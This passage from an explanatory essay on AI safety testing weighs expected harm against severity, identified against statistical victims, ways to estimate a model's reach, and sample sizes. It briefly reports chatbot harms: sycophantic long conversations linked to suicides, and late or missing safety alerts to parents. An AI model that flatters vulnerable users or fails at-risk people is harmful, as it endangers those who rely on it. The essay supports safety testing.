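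The disagreement is clearer when a grave harm is very unlikely. Suppose the chance that the triage tool has its fault is one in a million instead of 1%. Its expected harm falls from £40,000 to £4, against £100,000 for the budgeting app. A tester who adds up expected harm would leave the triage tool alone, but one who always puts the gravest harm first would still start with it. That tester would also struggle to rank other products, because almost any product could contribute to somebody's death. A workable severity-first rule therefore needs someone to choose a minimum likelihood.

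One reason to put grave harms first is that a company can't reverse a patient's death the way it can refund a customer's £50. Someone who adds up expected harm can account for this by counting only the loss that remains after the refund. If each customer got the money back but lost £5 worth of time, the budgeting app's expected harm would fall to £10,000, and the triage tool would come first under either rule. Some of the disagreement therefore comes from careless estimates of harm.

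The remaining question is whether enough small losses can ever outweigh a grave one. With ten times as many customers, the app would return to £100,000 and to the top of the list. *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* (Steuwer, 2021) retells the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's well-known example against this kind of adding up. Jones is receiving extremely painful electric shocks in the television transmitter room where he works. Rescuers can free him only by interrupting a World Cup match for fifteen minutes, which would upset millions of viewers. Most people think the rescuers should help Jones however many viewers there are. No viewer suffers anything close to what Jones suffers, and nobody feels the viewers' combined annoyance.

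Many philosophers who accept this still consider how many people are affected when harms are similarly serious. A tester could do the same by sorting harms into a few broad bands, such as death and lasting injury, serious but temporary harm, and annoyance, and adding up the expected harm within each band. As with the cells of a risk matrix, a very common harm just below a boundary would rank below a rare one just above it. Bands also don't help when both harms are deaths, which raises the question of whether it matters if the victims can be named.

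### Lives with names and lives in statistics

The economist Thomas Schelling distinguished between individual and statistical lives in a 1968 essay, *The Life You Save May Be Your Own*. He expected that if a six-year-old girl needed thousands of dollars for an operation that would keep her alive until Christmas, the public would flood the post office with donations. But if a state let its hospitals decline for lack of tax revenue, and a few more patients died each year as a result, he expected hardly anyone to donate.

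A victim can be identified without being named. In *Reasonable Disagreement about Identified vs. Statistical Victims* (2012), the philosopher Norman Daniels gives the example of a man lying injured in a wrecked car on a particular street corner. The statistical victim is whoever will have a similar crash tomorrow, judging by traffic records. Most of the people an AI test protects are statistical in this sense, and if the test works, nobody learns who they were.

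Schelling's comparison changes several things at once, because the girl has an age and a story and is one person instead of a scattered group. Small and Loewenstein (2003) removed the personal details in *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim*. In their laboratory study, people were more willing to compensate others who lost money when chance had already determined the losers than when it was about to, though they learned nothing about the losers in either case. In a field study, people gave more to a charity when it had already selected a family from a list than when it was going to select one from the same list.

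Jenni and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining the "Identifiable Victim Effect"*, compared four possible causes of the effect. The main one appeared to be the share of the group at risk that a rescue would save. An operation for one sick girl saves the whole group, because she is its only member, whereas a safer road saves a few drivers out of many thousands.

Later evidence suggests the effect is small. Lee and Feeley combined 41 studies in *The identifiable victim effect* and found an average correlation of 0.05 between identification and helping, so identification accounted for about a quarter of 1% of the variation in how much people helped. The effect was reliable mainly in narrow conditions, such as a photograph of a single poor child who bore little responsibility for being in need.

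A much-cited experiment has also failed to replicate. Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2007), in *Sympathy and callousness*, found that people gave more to an identified child than to statistical victims, and that teaching them about this made them give less to the child without giving more to the others. Maier, Wong and Feldman (2024), in *Revisiting and Rethinking the Identifiable Victim Effect*, found no effect of identification. They estimated that it explained 0.0% of the variation, with a 95% confidence interval that reached only 0.3%. The replication used hypothetical donations, which may explain some of the difference. Majumder, Tai and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting the impact of singularity on the Identified Victim Effect*, likewise found that the 2,003 Americans they tested were no more willing to contribute to one identified victim than to one unidentified victim.

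Some of the apparent preference for named victims may be indifference to how many people need help. *Helping one or helping many?*, a meta-analysis covering 13,259 people, found that people tend to help less as the group of victims gets larger. An experiment that compares one named child with millions of hungry people can't separate the two explanations. None of these studies examined professional testers, so they provide little reason to think a safety team would neglect users merely because it couldn't name them.

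Institutions may still favour identified people. *Identified Versus Statistical Lives* (Cohen, Daniels and Eyal, 2015) connects this preference to health systems that put treatment before prevention. Testing before a release is a kind of prevention, and it competes for staff with urgent complaints from users who have already been harmed.

### Can the preference be justified?

Dan Brock and Daniel Wikler argued in 2009 that every life has equal worth, so a health service has no moral reason to favour identified patients over the same number of statistical ones. Daniels at first agreed that this preference had no moral force, but later thought reasonable people could disagree about it. Johann Frick replied to Brock and Wikler in *Treatment versus prevention in the fight against HIV/AIDS* and defended giving priority to identified lives.

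Frick starts from contractualism, Scanlon's moral theory, which holds that an action is right if it follows from a principle that nobody could reasonably reject. People may reject a principle only because of what it would do to individuals. When people's interests conflict, contractualists therefore usually identify the strongest individual complaint against each option and choose the option whose strongest complaint is weakest. This explains why the rescuers should help Jones.

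The theory is harder to apply to risks, because we can judge complaints by people's prospects before the event (*ex ante*) or by what finally happens to them (*ex post*). Scanlon favoured judging by outcomes in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), but has since changed his position and credited Frick's work for the change. Frick's *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015) argues for judging by prospects, using an example about vaccines that Rüger's *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (2018) sets out in detail.

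A virus will kill a million children unless they get a vaccine. One vaccine would save them all but paralyse one of each child's legs. Another would give every child a 99.9% chance of full health and a 0.1% chance of death, so about 1,000 would die. If we judge by outcomes, we should choose the paralysing vaccine, because at least one child will almost certainly die with the other, and a dead child has a much stronger complaint than a child with a paralysed leg.

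Frick thinks this is a mistake, and asks what we would choose for one child, Ann, if we cared only about her. Suppose full health is worth 10 to her, life with a paralysed leg 8 and death 0. The risky vaccine is then worth 9.99 on average and the paralysing one 8. Every other child faces the same odds, so the risky vaccine is best for each of them, and we could justify our choice to any child, even one who died, as made in that child's interest. Hare (2016), in *Should We Wish Well to All?*, defends a similar step from individuals to groups, on the grounds that it is fine to act in one person's expected interests and that dealing with a group may amount to dealing with many individuals.

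Frick would reject a vaccine that was certain to fail 1,000 known children, even though the number of deaths would be about the same, because the doctors couldn't tell those children that the vaccine had been a good bet for them.

Rüger changes the story. Tests on all the children have identified exactly 1,000 whom the vaccine can't help, but the computer lost the results before anyone read them. As far as anyone can tell, each child again has a 99.9% chance of survival. On Frick's view the vaccine becomes acceptable, although the same children will die as before. Rüger can't see why a computer failure should make it acceptable.

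He also gives a harsher example, in which a villain has put 26 hostages in glass boxes, one of which is weak. You must let him shoot either at the weak box, which will kill the person inside, or at the other 25, which will leave each occupant slightly disfigured, at 9.5 out of 10. If you can see that Zeta is in the weak box, a contractualist would spare Zeta. If the boxes are opaque, and even the hostages don't know who is where, each hostage has an average prospect of 9.62 if he shoots at the weak box and 9.52 if he shoots at the others. Someone who judges by prospects must then let one person die to spare 25 people a minor injury, which is the kind of trade contractualists usually criticize utilitarians for making.

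Frick's direct argument for prioritizing identified lives uses the example of Jones, a miner who will die without an expensive rescue. The same money could make the mine safer for 100 future workers, cutting each one's risk of a fatal accident from 3% to 1% and saving two lives on average. Frick would rescue Jones, because no other miner has nearly as strong a claim. But if there were 1,000 future workers, the safety work would save 20 lives on average, and Frick admits that his view then "goes too far". He suggests that the much greater loss of life should count as well. Rüger objects that Frick is borrowing from utilitarianism whenever his own theory gives an unwelcome answer.

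In the mine example, Jones has the strongest claim because he will certainly die without help. As Rüger points out, the argument doesn't favour him for being identified, so the example doesn't show that names matter. If rescuers heard a miner knocking from a shaft and had no idea who he was, he would have the same claim.

### A release and a trial

Suppose a company is about to release a health app to a million people, and a flaw gives each user a 1-in-100,000 risk of death. A hospital is about to try an AI dosing system on 20 named patients, each of whom has a 1-in-4 risk of dying from its mistakes. A team can examine only one of the two, and whichever it examines will become safe. (The numbers are invented, and anyone who really knew them would halt the trial without a test.)

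The app's expected deaths are 1,000,000 × 1/100,000 = 10, and the trial's are 20 × 1/4 = 5. A team that adds up expected deaths would examine the app. Putting the gravest harm first doesn't change this, because both harms are deaths and the app is likely to cause more of them.

If the team judges by each person's prospects beforehand, it will examine the trial, because a patient's risk is 25,000 times a user's and the million small complaints each belong to a different person.

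Judging by outcomes takes more work, since nobody knows how many will die. Steuwer suggests that people who hold this view should rank the victims in every possible outcome and discount each position's complaint by its likelihood. The worst-off user is whoever fares worst, and the chance that this person dies is the chance of at least one death:

app: 1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 99.995%

trial: 1 − (3/4)^20 ≈ 99.7%

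This is nearly a tie, but the app is also worse at every lower position. If we divide the million users into 20 groups of 50,000 and pair each group with a patient, each group has a 39% chance of at least one death, compared with the patient's 25%. If the risks are independent, the app will cause more deaths than the trial about 89% of the time. A team that judges by outcomes would examine the app.

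That answer assumes the users' risks are independent, but with software they often aren't, because a single fault could affect everyone at once. Suppose the app has a 1-in-100,000 chance of killing all million users and otherwise kills nobody. The expected number of deaths is still 10 and each user's risk is unchanged, but the chance that anyone dies falls from 99.995% to 0.001%. The worst-off user's discounted complaint is now tiny, and a team that ranks complaints by outcome would switch to the trial.

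| How the team judges | App with independent risks | App with one shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| Adding up expected deaths | Examine the app | Examine the app |
| Each person's prospects beforehand | Examine the trial | Examine the trial |
| Outcomes, discounted by likelihood | Examine the app | Examine the trial |

People who judge by outcomes often accuse those who judge by prospects of neglecting statistical lives, but an example of Steuwer's shows that both can do so. In it, a gas has a 1-in-40-million chance of killing all 40 million Californians. Those who judge by outcomes could add up the Californians' tiny complaints, but then they would have trouble explaining why the football viewers' complaints shouldn't also be added up and weighed against that of the man in the transmitter room.

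Someone who favors adding up harms can tell the patients that they would have agreed to this rule before they knew which group they were in, because a person with an equal chance of being any of the 1,000,020 people would face half the risk if the team examined the app. The patients can reply that they do know which group they are in, and that under this rule a 1-in-4 risk of death counts as only a small part of a large total.

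A team that chose the trial could tell each user that people run risks of 1 in 100,000 for minor conveniences. That is a good answer for one release, but if companies made the same choice a thousand times, the same users would face a combined risk of about 1%. The team should therefore judge its policy across many releases. John (2014), in *Risk, Contractualism, and Rose's "Prevention Paradox"*, describes the same conflict in public health, between saving the greater number and saving those most at risk. John thinks judging by prospects fits many intuitions about prevention but can't provide a complete ethics of risk.

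The choice also affects how much to spend on preventing unlikely catastrophes. Rethink Priorities' *If Contractualism, Then AMF* asks what anyone could say to a desperately poor person to justify moving money from malaria prevention to reducing existential risk. A tester who judged by prospects might similarly struggle to justify spending months testing for a very unlikely disaster while a product already on sale exposed some of its users to serious danger.

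People who judge by outcomes reply to both sides that somebody will almost certainly die if nobody examines the app, and that this death will be as bad as a patient's. But the same reasoning could rule out ordinary activities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Bob, who benefits from cars for years until a careful driver accidentally kills him. If Bob's complaint after his death is decisive, nobody may drive. Fried (2012), in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?*, argues that contractualists can't escape this problem because their principles either amount to adding up harms and benefits under another name or, if they cover everyday activities that carry some risk, would forbid all action.

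Fried's criticism is a strong reason to start from expected harm when ranking large numbers of AI releases, nearly all of which carry some small risk. But the total doesn't show how the risk is distributed among people. Reporting the highest individual risk next to the total takes almost no extra work, and it lets the decision-maker see when the two measures would put different products first.

### Unnamed, at low risk or vulnerable

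The patients' special claim comes from the size of their risk, not from their being identifiable. Each patient would still have a 1-in-4 risk of death if the hospital replaced their names with numbers, and each of the million users would still have a 1-in-100,000 risk if the company gave the testers a full list of names. Whichever way the team judged, neither change would alter its choice.

Being identified is easily confused with being at high risk, because the named people in these debates are usually also in great danger. Cohen and colleagues include both features when they define the effect as a greater inclination to help people identified as being at high risk of great harm. A developer might argue that its unknown users have weaker claims because they are only statistics. If it means that each user's risk is small, it needs evidence about the risk, and not knowing who the users are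 doesn't provide any.

The choice is harder when nobody can identify the people in danger. Suppose the app has a different flaw, which has a 1-in-4 chance of killing any user with a certain rare condition. Twenty of the million users have the condition, but nobody knows which ones. Given what anyone knows, each user's risk is 20/1,000,000 × 1/4, or 1 in 200,000. On Frick's view, this flaw should now come after one that gives every user a 1-in-100,000 risk, even though the 20 people with the condition still face a 1-in-4 chance of being killed.

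Steuwer answers this with a case from the philosopher Michael Otsuka. A government must release a hazard over Florida, where a man called Bob Johnson will lose his leg, or over California, where it will kill the one resident with a particular genetic predisposition, whom nobody can identify. Steuwer argues that the Californian is already a definite person facing certain death, and can object as strongly as someone with a known name. If a giant roulette wheel were going to pick the victim by chance, no particular person would be facing certain death yet, and Steuwer would allow the hazard over California, though Otsuka would still choose Florida.

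This seems a better guide for testers than Frick's view, under which a company could weaken its users' claims by keeping poorer records. It also suggests looking for kinds of people whom a flaw would seriously harm, such as users who take a medicine that the app never asks about. A tester can describe these users and simulate their requests without finding any of them.

Knowing who is at risk can still matter once a rescue is under way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses two ambulance policies from the philosopher Frances Kamm. Many people would let ambulances speed if this saved five patients for every pedestrian killed, but would also let a driver brake for a pedestrian in plain view, even if five patients died because of the delay. A safety team could similarly plan its tests by expected harm and still interrupt them to help a particular user in immediate danger. Kamm's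 cases don't show that the team should reserve testing time in advance for people it can name.

Some users can be especially vulnerable even when nobody can be named and the average risk is low. Suppose 10,000 of the app's million users are teenagers, and five of the ten expected deaths fall among them. Each teenager's risk is then 1 in 2,000, which is 50 times the average, while everyone else's is about 1 in 198,000. The teenagers are as anonymous as the other users, and their risk is still far below the patients'. The app's expected deaths still total ten, so a team that considers only the total has no extra reason to examine it. A team that judges by each person's prospects has a reason 50 times as strong as before, though still not strong enough to put the app ahead of the trial. Some people would also give the teenagers priority because they are young or less able to protect themselves,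 and that reason would hold even if their risk were average.

Bystanders may have a stronger complaint than users who run the same risk. The encyclopedia's example is Jeb, an Amish farmer who never flies and dies when debris from an airliner falls on his farm. Unlike a passenger, Jeb gets nothing in return for the risk. One reply is that he benefits from the same general freedom that lets other people fly, because it also lets him pursue his own way of life. That reply is less convincing when the company could have reduced the danger cheaply. A person whom an AI system wrongly reports to the police may likewise have no use for the system.

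## How can reach be estimated when the users are unknown?

The examples so far have assumed a known number of users, such as a million for the health app. In practice, somebody has to estimate that number, often before launch. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025) explains how a regulator could count a model's users. The study was written for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service.

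Reach here means the number of people who interact directly with a given model by giving it input and getting a response. This includes people who type into a chatbot and programmers whose code sends requests to the model, but not people who read an AI-written article or whose email passes through an AI spam filter.

### Counting users

The study's basic measure is the number of users who send a model more than N requests within a time T. It counts each registered account as a user if people have to log in, and otherwise counts IP addresses, the numbers that identify internet connections. Counting IP addresses is less accurate, because one person may use several and an office may share one. For access through an API, the study counts customer accounts, not requests.

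Röttger and colleagues would set N above 1, to leave out people who try a model once, but low enough to keep casual users. They suggest a month for the period T. User totals for different products aren't directly comparable if they cover different periods. For example, ChatGPT has more than a billion users a week and Google's Gemini app has a billion a month, according to TVN24's *Globalny fenomen. Ponad miliard każdego tygodnia*.

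Counting requests suits chatbots better than some newer products. Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026) describes OpenAI's "dots" as agents that are always on and act without being prompted. A person could send a dot two requests in a month while it monitored their email and calendar every day, and a count limited to people who make at least N requests a month would miss that person if N were high.

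The study proposes that every provider above a minimum size report each month how many users it has for each model, and that the regulator add up the reports. A provider is whoever makes the model available, which might be its developer, a cloud company or an employer that runs it for staff. The study expects the minimum to be in the thousands of users, which would cover hundreds of providers. It suggests that reach might start to count towards a model's legal classification at millions of users, a much higher threshold than the 10,000 registered business users in the EU AI Act. Nobody knows how many providers there are or how many people each one serves, so reporting would begin several months before the regulator set the thresholds.

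Some people would appear twice, for example if they use the same model through two companies. Röttger and colleagues think this effect would be negligible, though they don't measure the overlap.

Several easier ways to estimate a model's reach have drawbacks. Downloads, search volume and news coverage indicate that a model is popular, but not how many people used it last month or how many of them were in the EU. Developers could also inflate some of these figures. Survey respondents may know they use ChatGPT but not which model is answering them, and surveying a representative sample in every member state each month would be expensive.

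These are good reasons to keep such figures out of a legal threshold, where a regulator must know when a model rises above or falls below it. A tester deciding how to spend five weeks needs less precision, and it may be enough to know whether a product has ten thousand users or ten million. Surveys can help with that, and Röttger and colleagues accept that surveys might give reasonable estimates for whole products. Download counts are less reliable than surveys even for rough estimates, because a hosting company can download a model once and serve a million people with it, and an automated script can download it a thousand times without anyone using the model.

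### What the count leaves out

An API customer may be one researcher or a bank with millions of account holders. Röttger and colleagues acknowledge that counting API customers alone could greatly underestimate reach. They propose requiring the bank to report its own users as well.

This works for large businesses but could miss many small ones. Suppose the minimum for reporting is 2,000 users, and 3,000 small firms each offer the same model to 1,500 people. None of the firms has to report, and the API provider reports only the 3,000 firms as users, so the 4.5 million people they serve don't appear anywhere. According to the study, a few large providers are likely to serve most users, which would keep the gap small, but only the reports could confirm this.

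The study also leaves out people who run a model on their own computers for personal use, on the grounds that they are too few to affect a threshold in the millions and that requiring individuals to report would be impractical. Leaving them out is sensible for counting users but less helpful to testers worried about misuse, because one person with an altered private copy could seriously harm many others.

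The largest omission is indirect exposure. Röttger and colleagues exclude it because nearly every internet user comes across the output of the major models, so including it would make the models' reach look alike. But this also leaves out people with a lot at stake. If a clinician put a patient's notes into a chatbot, only the clinician would count as a user. A tester could keep a second count of the people the system helps make decisions about. That would include the patient without adding everyone who has seen an AI-generated advertisement.

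### Can wide use cause a catastrophe?

Röttger and colleagues are mainly concerned with bias. A chatbot that frames a political question in a slanted way may have little effect on one person, but the effects could add up across millions of conversations. They argue that reach alone doesn't plausibly cause catastrophes, and that its harms are therefore likely to be less severe than those of highly capable models. They also think harms from reach are "almost certainly materialising right now", because so many people already use these models.

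The claim about catastrophes depends heavily on the word "alone", because the study covers only harms that would be absent if few people used the model, and it excludes models used in critical places such as hospitals and financial systems. A popular model can also have a dangerous fault, and its reach determines how many people the fault affects. If the health app with a 1-in-100,000 chance of killing all its users did kill them, the deaths would be a catastrophe with a million users and a much smaller disaster with twenty.

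Harm from ordinary use can also be severe for individuals. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* cites a Wall Street Journal report that linked long ChatGPT conversations to at least seven suicides and a mass shooting. Many of the cases involved the older GPT-4o model. These links don't establish that the chatbot caused the deaths, but they are a reason not to assume that widely used deployments cause only mild harm.

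The claim that harm is already occurring is more convincing, because biased answers can cause harm without an attacker. But the study doesn't measure the harm, so we can be almost sure that there is some without knowing how much. A developer would therefore gain little by checking whether the problem exists, as with the chatbot that was 90% likely to have a flaw. It would learn more by measuring how large the bias is and whether a proposed fix reduces it.

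### Starting from the previous version

A new model often replaces an old one inside the same product and inherits that product's users. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) reported that ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users by July 2025, who sent 18 billion messages a week, or about 26 each. GPT-5 became the default model the following month, so a tester could have estimated its early reach at several hundred million before the public had used it. The 700 million figure somewhat overstates the number of people because it counts accounts and browsers.

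For other releases, a tester can adjust the old total in steps:

expected users in a class = current users × expected growth × share who will get the release × share in the class

The last term requires some knowledge of who uses the product and for what. Chatterji and colleagues took a random sample of about 1.1 million conversations and one message from each. Software removed personal details, and a language model then sorted the messages into categories, using up to ten earlier messages as context. No researcher read them. Anthropic's system, which *Clio* (2024) introduced, also has AI models read the conversations, but it groups similar ones into clusters and describes each cluster. (Developers can also replay old conversations through a new model to test it.)

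Past data show that such a forecast can be badly wrong. In June 2024, 53% of ChatGPT messages were unrelated to work. A tester who applied that share to June 2025, even with the correct total of 2,627 million messages a day, would have expected about 1,390 million non-work messages a day. The actual figure was 1,911 million. The tester's estimate for work messages would have been about 73% too high.

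Watching new sign-ups wouldn't have corrected this, because most of the change came from existing users. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) found that people sent 50% more messages a day six months after joining than when they joined, and had tried twice as many kinds of task. Claude's users are also doing a wider range of tasks. The ten most common tasks fell from 24% to 19% of Claude.ai traffic in three months, according to a report covered in The Decoder's *Anthropic's new data shows AI skill builds over time*.

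New features can change the mix of messages faster. After ChatGPT gained better image generation in spring 2025, the share of messages involving images and other media spiked, then settled well above its old level. The users change too. According to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026), the share of messages from people over 35 rose by more than ten percentage points within a year in France and Czechia. A predecessor is therefore a better guide to how many people will use a new release than to what they will ask, and it is least reliable for the release's new features.

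Estimates of reach also depend on the time of year. For its March report on Claude, Anthropic (2026) used conversations from 5 to 12 February. By June, Anthropic (2026) had switched to sampling every day, and found that tax questions were eight times as common on 14 April, the day before the US filing deadline, as on an average day in May. A tester who relied on that February week could easily have underestimated how many people would ask for tax advice in April.

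A product without a predecessor has no past usage to extrapolate from, but the number of people eligible for it limits how many direct users it can have. When OpenAI extended dots to its $20-a-month plan in December 2026, more than 100 million people were paying for ChatGPT in some form. Dots could therefore reach roughly that many direct users at most, and probably far fewer at first. This limit does not include people who send those users emails that a dot reads.

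### A small rate in a large population

In OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), published that October, the company estimated that 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. It called these conversations extremely rare. With 800 million weekly users, the calculation is

800,000,000 × 0.0015 = 1,200,000 people a week

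The Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* gives this total and a second one, 560,000, for the 0.07% of users who showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. OpenAI notes that some people fall into both groups, so adding the two totals would count them twice.

ChatGPT has since grown, and in August 2026, NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* applied the same rate to 900 million users.

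| Weekly users | Date of the user figure | People a week at 0.15% |
|---|---|---|
| 800 million | October 2025 | 1.2 million |
| 900 million | August 2026 | 1.35 million |
| 1.2 billion | December 2026 | 1.8 million |

Only the number of users changes in this table. The rate is from 2025, and both the models and the mix of users have changed since. If the true rate had fallen to 0.10%, the latest total would again be 1.2 million.

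The original rate is uncertain too. OpenAI warns that small differences in how it measures such rare conversations can change the result substantially, and that it has to accept some false alarms to detect a useful share of the real cases. Its post doesn't give the detection system's error rates, but invented ones show how much they could matter. Suppose 0.10% of users, or 800,000 people, really showed these signs, and the system caught 80% of them and wrongly flagged 0.07% of everyone else. It would flag about 0.15% of users, and nearly half of them would be false alarms. If the system instead raised no false alarms and caught only half the real cases, the same 0.15% would mean that 2.4 million people showed these signs.

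A weekly figure also can't be converted to a yearly one without knowing how many people return. If the same 1.2 million people appeared every week, the yearly total would be 1.2 million. If they were different people each week, it would be about 62 million. A tester would need to follow accounts over time to narrow that range.

None of these totals counts people whom ChatGPT has harmed, and many of the conversations may have helped. The failure rate in OpenAI's published test can't be applied to the 1.2 million, because OpenAI chose the test conversations for being likely to cause failures and says the error rates don't represent normal use. GPT-5 behaved as intended 91% of the time on that test, which had more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide. Multiplying the 1.2 million by the other 9% would give 108,000 people a week, but that figure would be unreliable. Digital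 Trends reports that newer models followed OpenAI's policies in about 99% of responses in long simulated conversations about self-harm, but simulated conversations don't give a rate for real users either.

The calculation gives the size of the group for whom a failure could be most serious. If 1.8 million people a week are in that group, each additional 1% who get a bad response is another 18,000 people. A developer could therefore justify a lot of testing for conversations that make up a tiny share of its traffic. OpenAI estimated that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts.

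The share of messages about a topic is generally a poor guide to the share of people who raise it. Chatterji and colleagues classed only 1.9% of ChatGPT messages as being about relationships and personal reflection. NPR cites a study in *JAMA Pediatrics* in which as many as one in five teenagers and young adults used digital tools, including chatbots, for their mental health. The two findings cover different people and products, but both could be true of the same chatbot if many users asked for such help occasionally and sent far more messages about other things.

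### Estimating by class of person

A tester who can't identify individual users can still describe the kinds of people among them and estimate how many of each there are. Regulators in other fields have long done this. Under the US Toxic Substances Control Act, the Environmental Protection Agency must consider the risk a chemical poses to "potentially exposed or susceptible subpopulations". These groups may face more risk than the general population because they are exposed to more of the chemical or are more sensitive to it. The Act's examples are infants, children, pregnant women, workers and the elderly. The agency can estimate how much solvent dry cleaners breathe in without identifying individual workers.

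The distinction between exposure and susceptibility is also useful for AI. According to OpenAI's first report on teenage users, fewer than 2% of them use ChatGPT for more than three hours at a stretch (The Korea Times, *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day*, 2026). These teenagers are highly exposed, which the average of under 15 minutes a day doesn't show. Someone in a suicidal crisis may be highly susceptible to harm from a single short conversation.

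Article 27 of the EU AI Act takes a similar approach, requiring some organisations to assess, before first using a high-risk AI system, how it could affect people's fundamental rights. The duty covers public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and companies that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. Among other things, each must describe the categories of people its use of the system is likely to affect, the specific harms they might suffer, and how long and how often it will use the system. The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems of this kind, to 2 December 2027 at the latest.

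An assessment under Article 27 of the EU AI Act covers loan applicants even if they never use the AI system, so it includes some of the people whom Röttger and colleagues leave out. But it doesn't require anyone to count them. It also applies to an organisation with a particular use in mind, whereas the developer of a general-purpose model may not know how its customers will use it.

Suppose a city plans to release a chatbot that advises people on housing benefits. It expects 200,000 users, and its existing records show roughly what kinds of people apply. Small tests suggest how often each group would get advice bad enough to cost them money they are owed. (All the numbers are invented.)

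| Class | Expected users | Rate of serious errors | People harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants asking in fluent English | 170,000 | 0.1% | 170 |
| Applicants with limited English | 24,000 | 1% | 240 |
| People asking on behalf of a disabled relative | 6,000 | 2% | 120 |

The expected total is 530 people harmed. Testing the chatbot only in fluent English and assuming the same error rate for everyone would have given an estimate of 200. People with limited English are 12% of the users and 45% of those harmed, so they are a good place to start testing. The third row needs care because the person typing isn't the one who loses the money. The city also has to choose one row for someone with limited English who is asking on behalf of a disabled relative, or it will count that person twice.

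A class of users can be too broad to be useful. *India is the No. 2 market for Claude* (The Indian Express, 2026) reports that India ranks second in total Claude use but 101st of 116 countries in use per working-age person. More than half of Indian use comes from three states and Delhi, and much of it is software work, so a developer that treated "users in India" as one class would mostly learn about programmers.

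### Who is missing from usage records

Usage studies deliberately leave out several groups for practical or ethical reasons. Chatterji and colleagues excluded messages from users who gave an age under 18, weren't logged in, or had opted out of model training. They also excluded deleted conversations, accounts that OpenAI had banned, and business and education plans. Together, these exclusions remove teenagers and some of the people most likely to misuse the product, although teenagers who gave a false age may still be in the sample, counted as adults.

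The later data have similar gaps. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), updated in October, covers only plans that individuals usually manage, and OpenAI says the data probably underrepresent business and technical use. Anthropic's June report includes only API traffic that goes directly through Anthropic, so it leaves out traffic from customers who reach Claude through a cloud provider.

People who protect their privacy are also missing from some records. *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (2026) found that people who knew whether their AI assistant trained on their conversations used more protective measures, such as deleting their history or using the assistant while signed out. Concern about privacy was similar in every age group, but the oldest users were half as likely as the youngest to know this. The remaining conversations may therefore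 overrepresent people who don't realise how companies use their conversations.

Privacy protections can also hide small groups. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) explains that Clio removes clusters with few conversations or few users, for example those with fewer than 50 conversations. This makes individuals harder to identify, but it also means that a rare medical condition, or a new kind of misuse that only a few people have tried, may never appear in the results. A tester shouldn't take its absence as evidence that nobody is affected.

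Heavy users count for more than light ones in a random sample of conversations. El Observador's *Uruguay lidera América Latina en uso per cápita de Claude* explains an index that divides a country's share of Claude use by its share of the world's working-age population. Australia scores 6.40 and Haiti 0.14, so a random sample would include about 46 times as many conversations per working-age Australian as per working-age Haitian. Surveys of users can also be unrepresentative. In the survey that Anthropic linked to its usage data, only 12% of respondents were women and about 30% worked in computing or mathematics.

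Testers can still examine how a product treats people who are missing from the records by posing as them. Common Sense Media, a non-profit that studies children's use of technology, set up more than a dozen accounts to test ChatGPT's version for teenagers. The Korea Times reports that alerts to parents about suicide, self-harm or eating disorders often came late or not at all. OpenAI replied that the parental controls can take hours to become fully active, and that much of the testing may have happened before then. Common Sense Media said that some accounts had been linked long enough, and that none of them produced a timely alert.

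## What can a small test show about a very large and unknown public?

A tester draws 3,000 conversations at random from a chatbot's expected traffic, runs them through a new model and finds no serious failures. The failure rate may still be above zero, because a rare failure may not have come up in the sample, but the tester can calculate how high the rate could plausibly be.

If the model fails in a share p of conversations, the chance that n independent conversations all go well is (1 − p)^n. We look for the p that makes this chance 5%, because at any higher rate a clean test would happen less than one time in twenty:

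(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

If n test conversations produce no failures, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. It comes from solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 for the failure rate p, using the fact that ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. After 3,000 conversations without a failure, the limit is 0.1%. On a service with 100 million conversations a day, a rate of 0.1% would mean 100,000 failures a day.

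The real number could be far lower, but this test can't show that. The tester would need 3 million conversations without a failure to lower the limit to 100 failures a day. One failure in n conversations raises the limit from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so one failure in 3,000 is compatible with a rate of up to 0.16%.

The rule also assumes that someone notices every failure and that the conversations are independent. If the software that grades the conversations catches only half of the failures, the limit doubles. A tester who runs 30 scripts 100 times each has 3,000 conversations, but if the script determines whether the model fails, the effective sample size is 30 and the limit is about 10%.

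### Groups that a random sample barely reaches

A random sample contains few conversations from small groups. If a group makes up 0.1% of traffic, it supplies only about 100 of 100,000 sampled conversations. If none of the 100,000 shows a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is 0.003% for the whole service but about 3% for the group. At 100 million conversations a day, each limit allows about 3,000 failures a day, so the test can't rule out that all 3,000 occur in this one group.

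The usual remedy is stratified sampling. The tester divides the traffic into groups, samples each group separately, and weights each group's result by its share of the traffic to get an overall rate. To reach a limit of 0.3% for the small group, the tester needs 1,000 clean conversations from that group. A random sample of all traffic would need about a million conversations to include that many.

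The tester still has to divide a fixed number of conversations among the groups. Let W be a group's share of the traffic, p its failure rate and n_group the number of conversations sampled from it. The variability of a single result is S = √(p(1 − p)), and the group adds W²S²/n_group to the variance of the overall estimate. One more conversation from the group reduces that variance by roughly W²S²/n_group². In the best division this gain is equal for every group, since otherwise the tester could do better by moving a conversation from one group to another. That gives

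n_group = n × WS / (sum of WS over all groups)

Larger groups and groups with more variable results therefore get more of the sample. Here is the formula applied to 10,000 test conversations for the housing-benefits chatbot from earlier.

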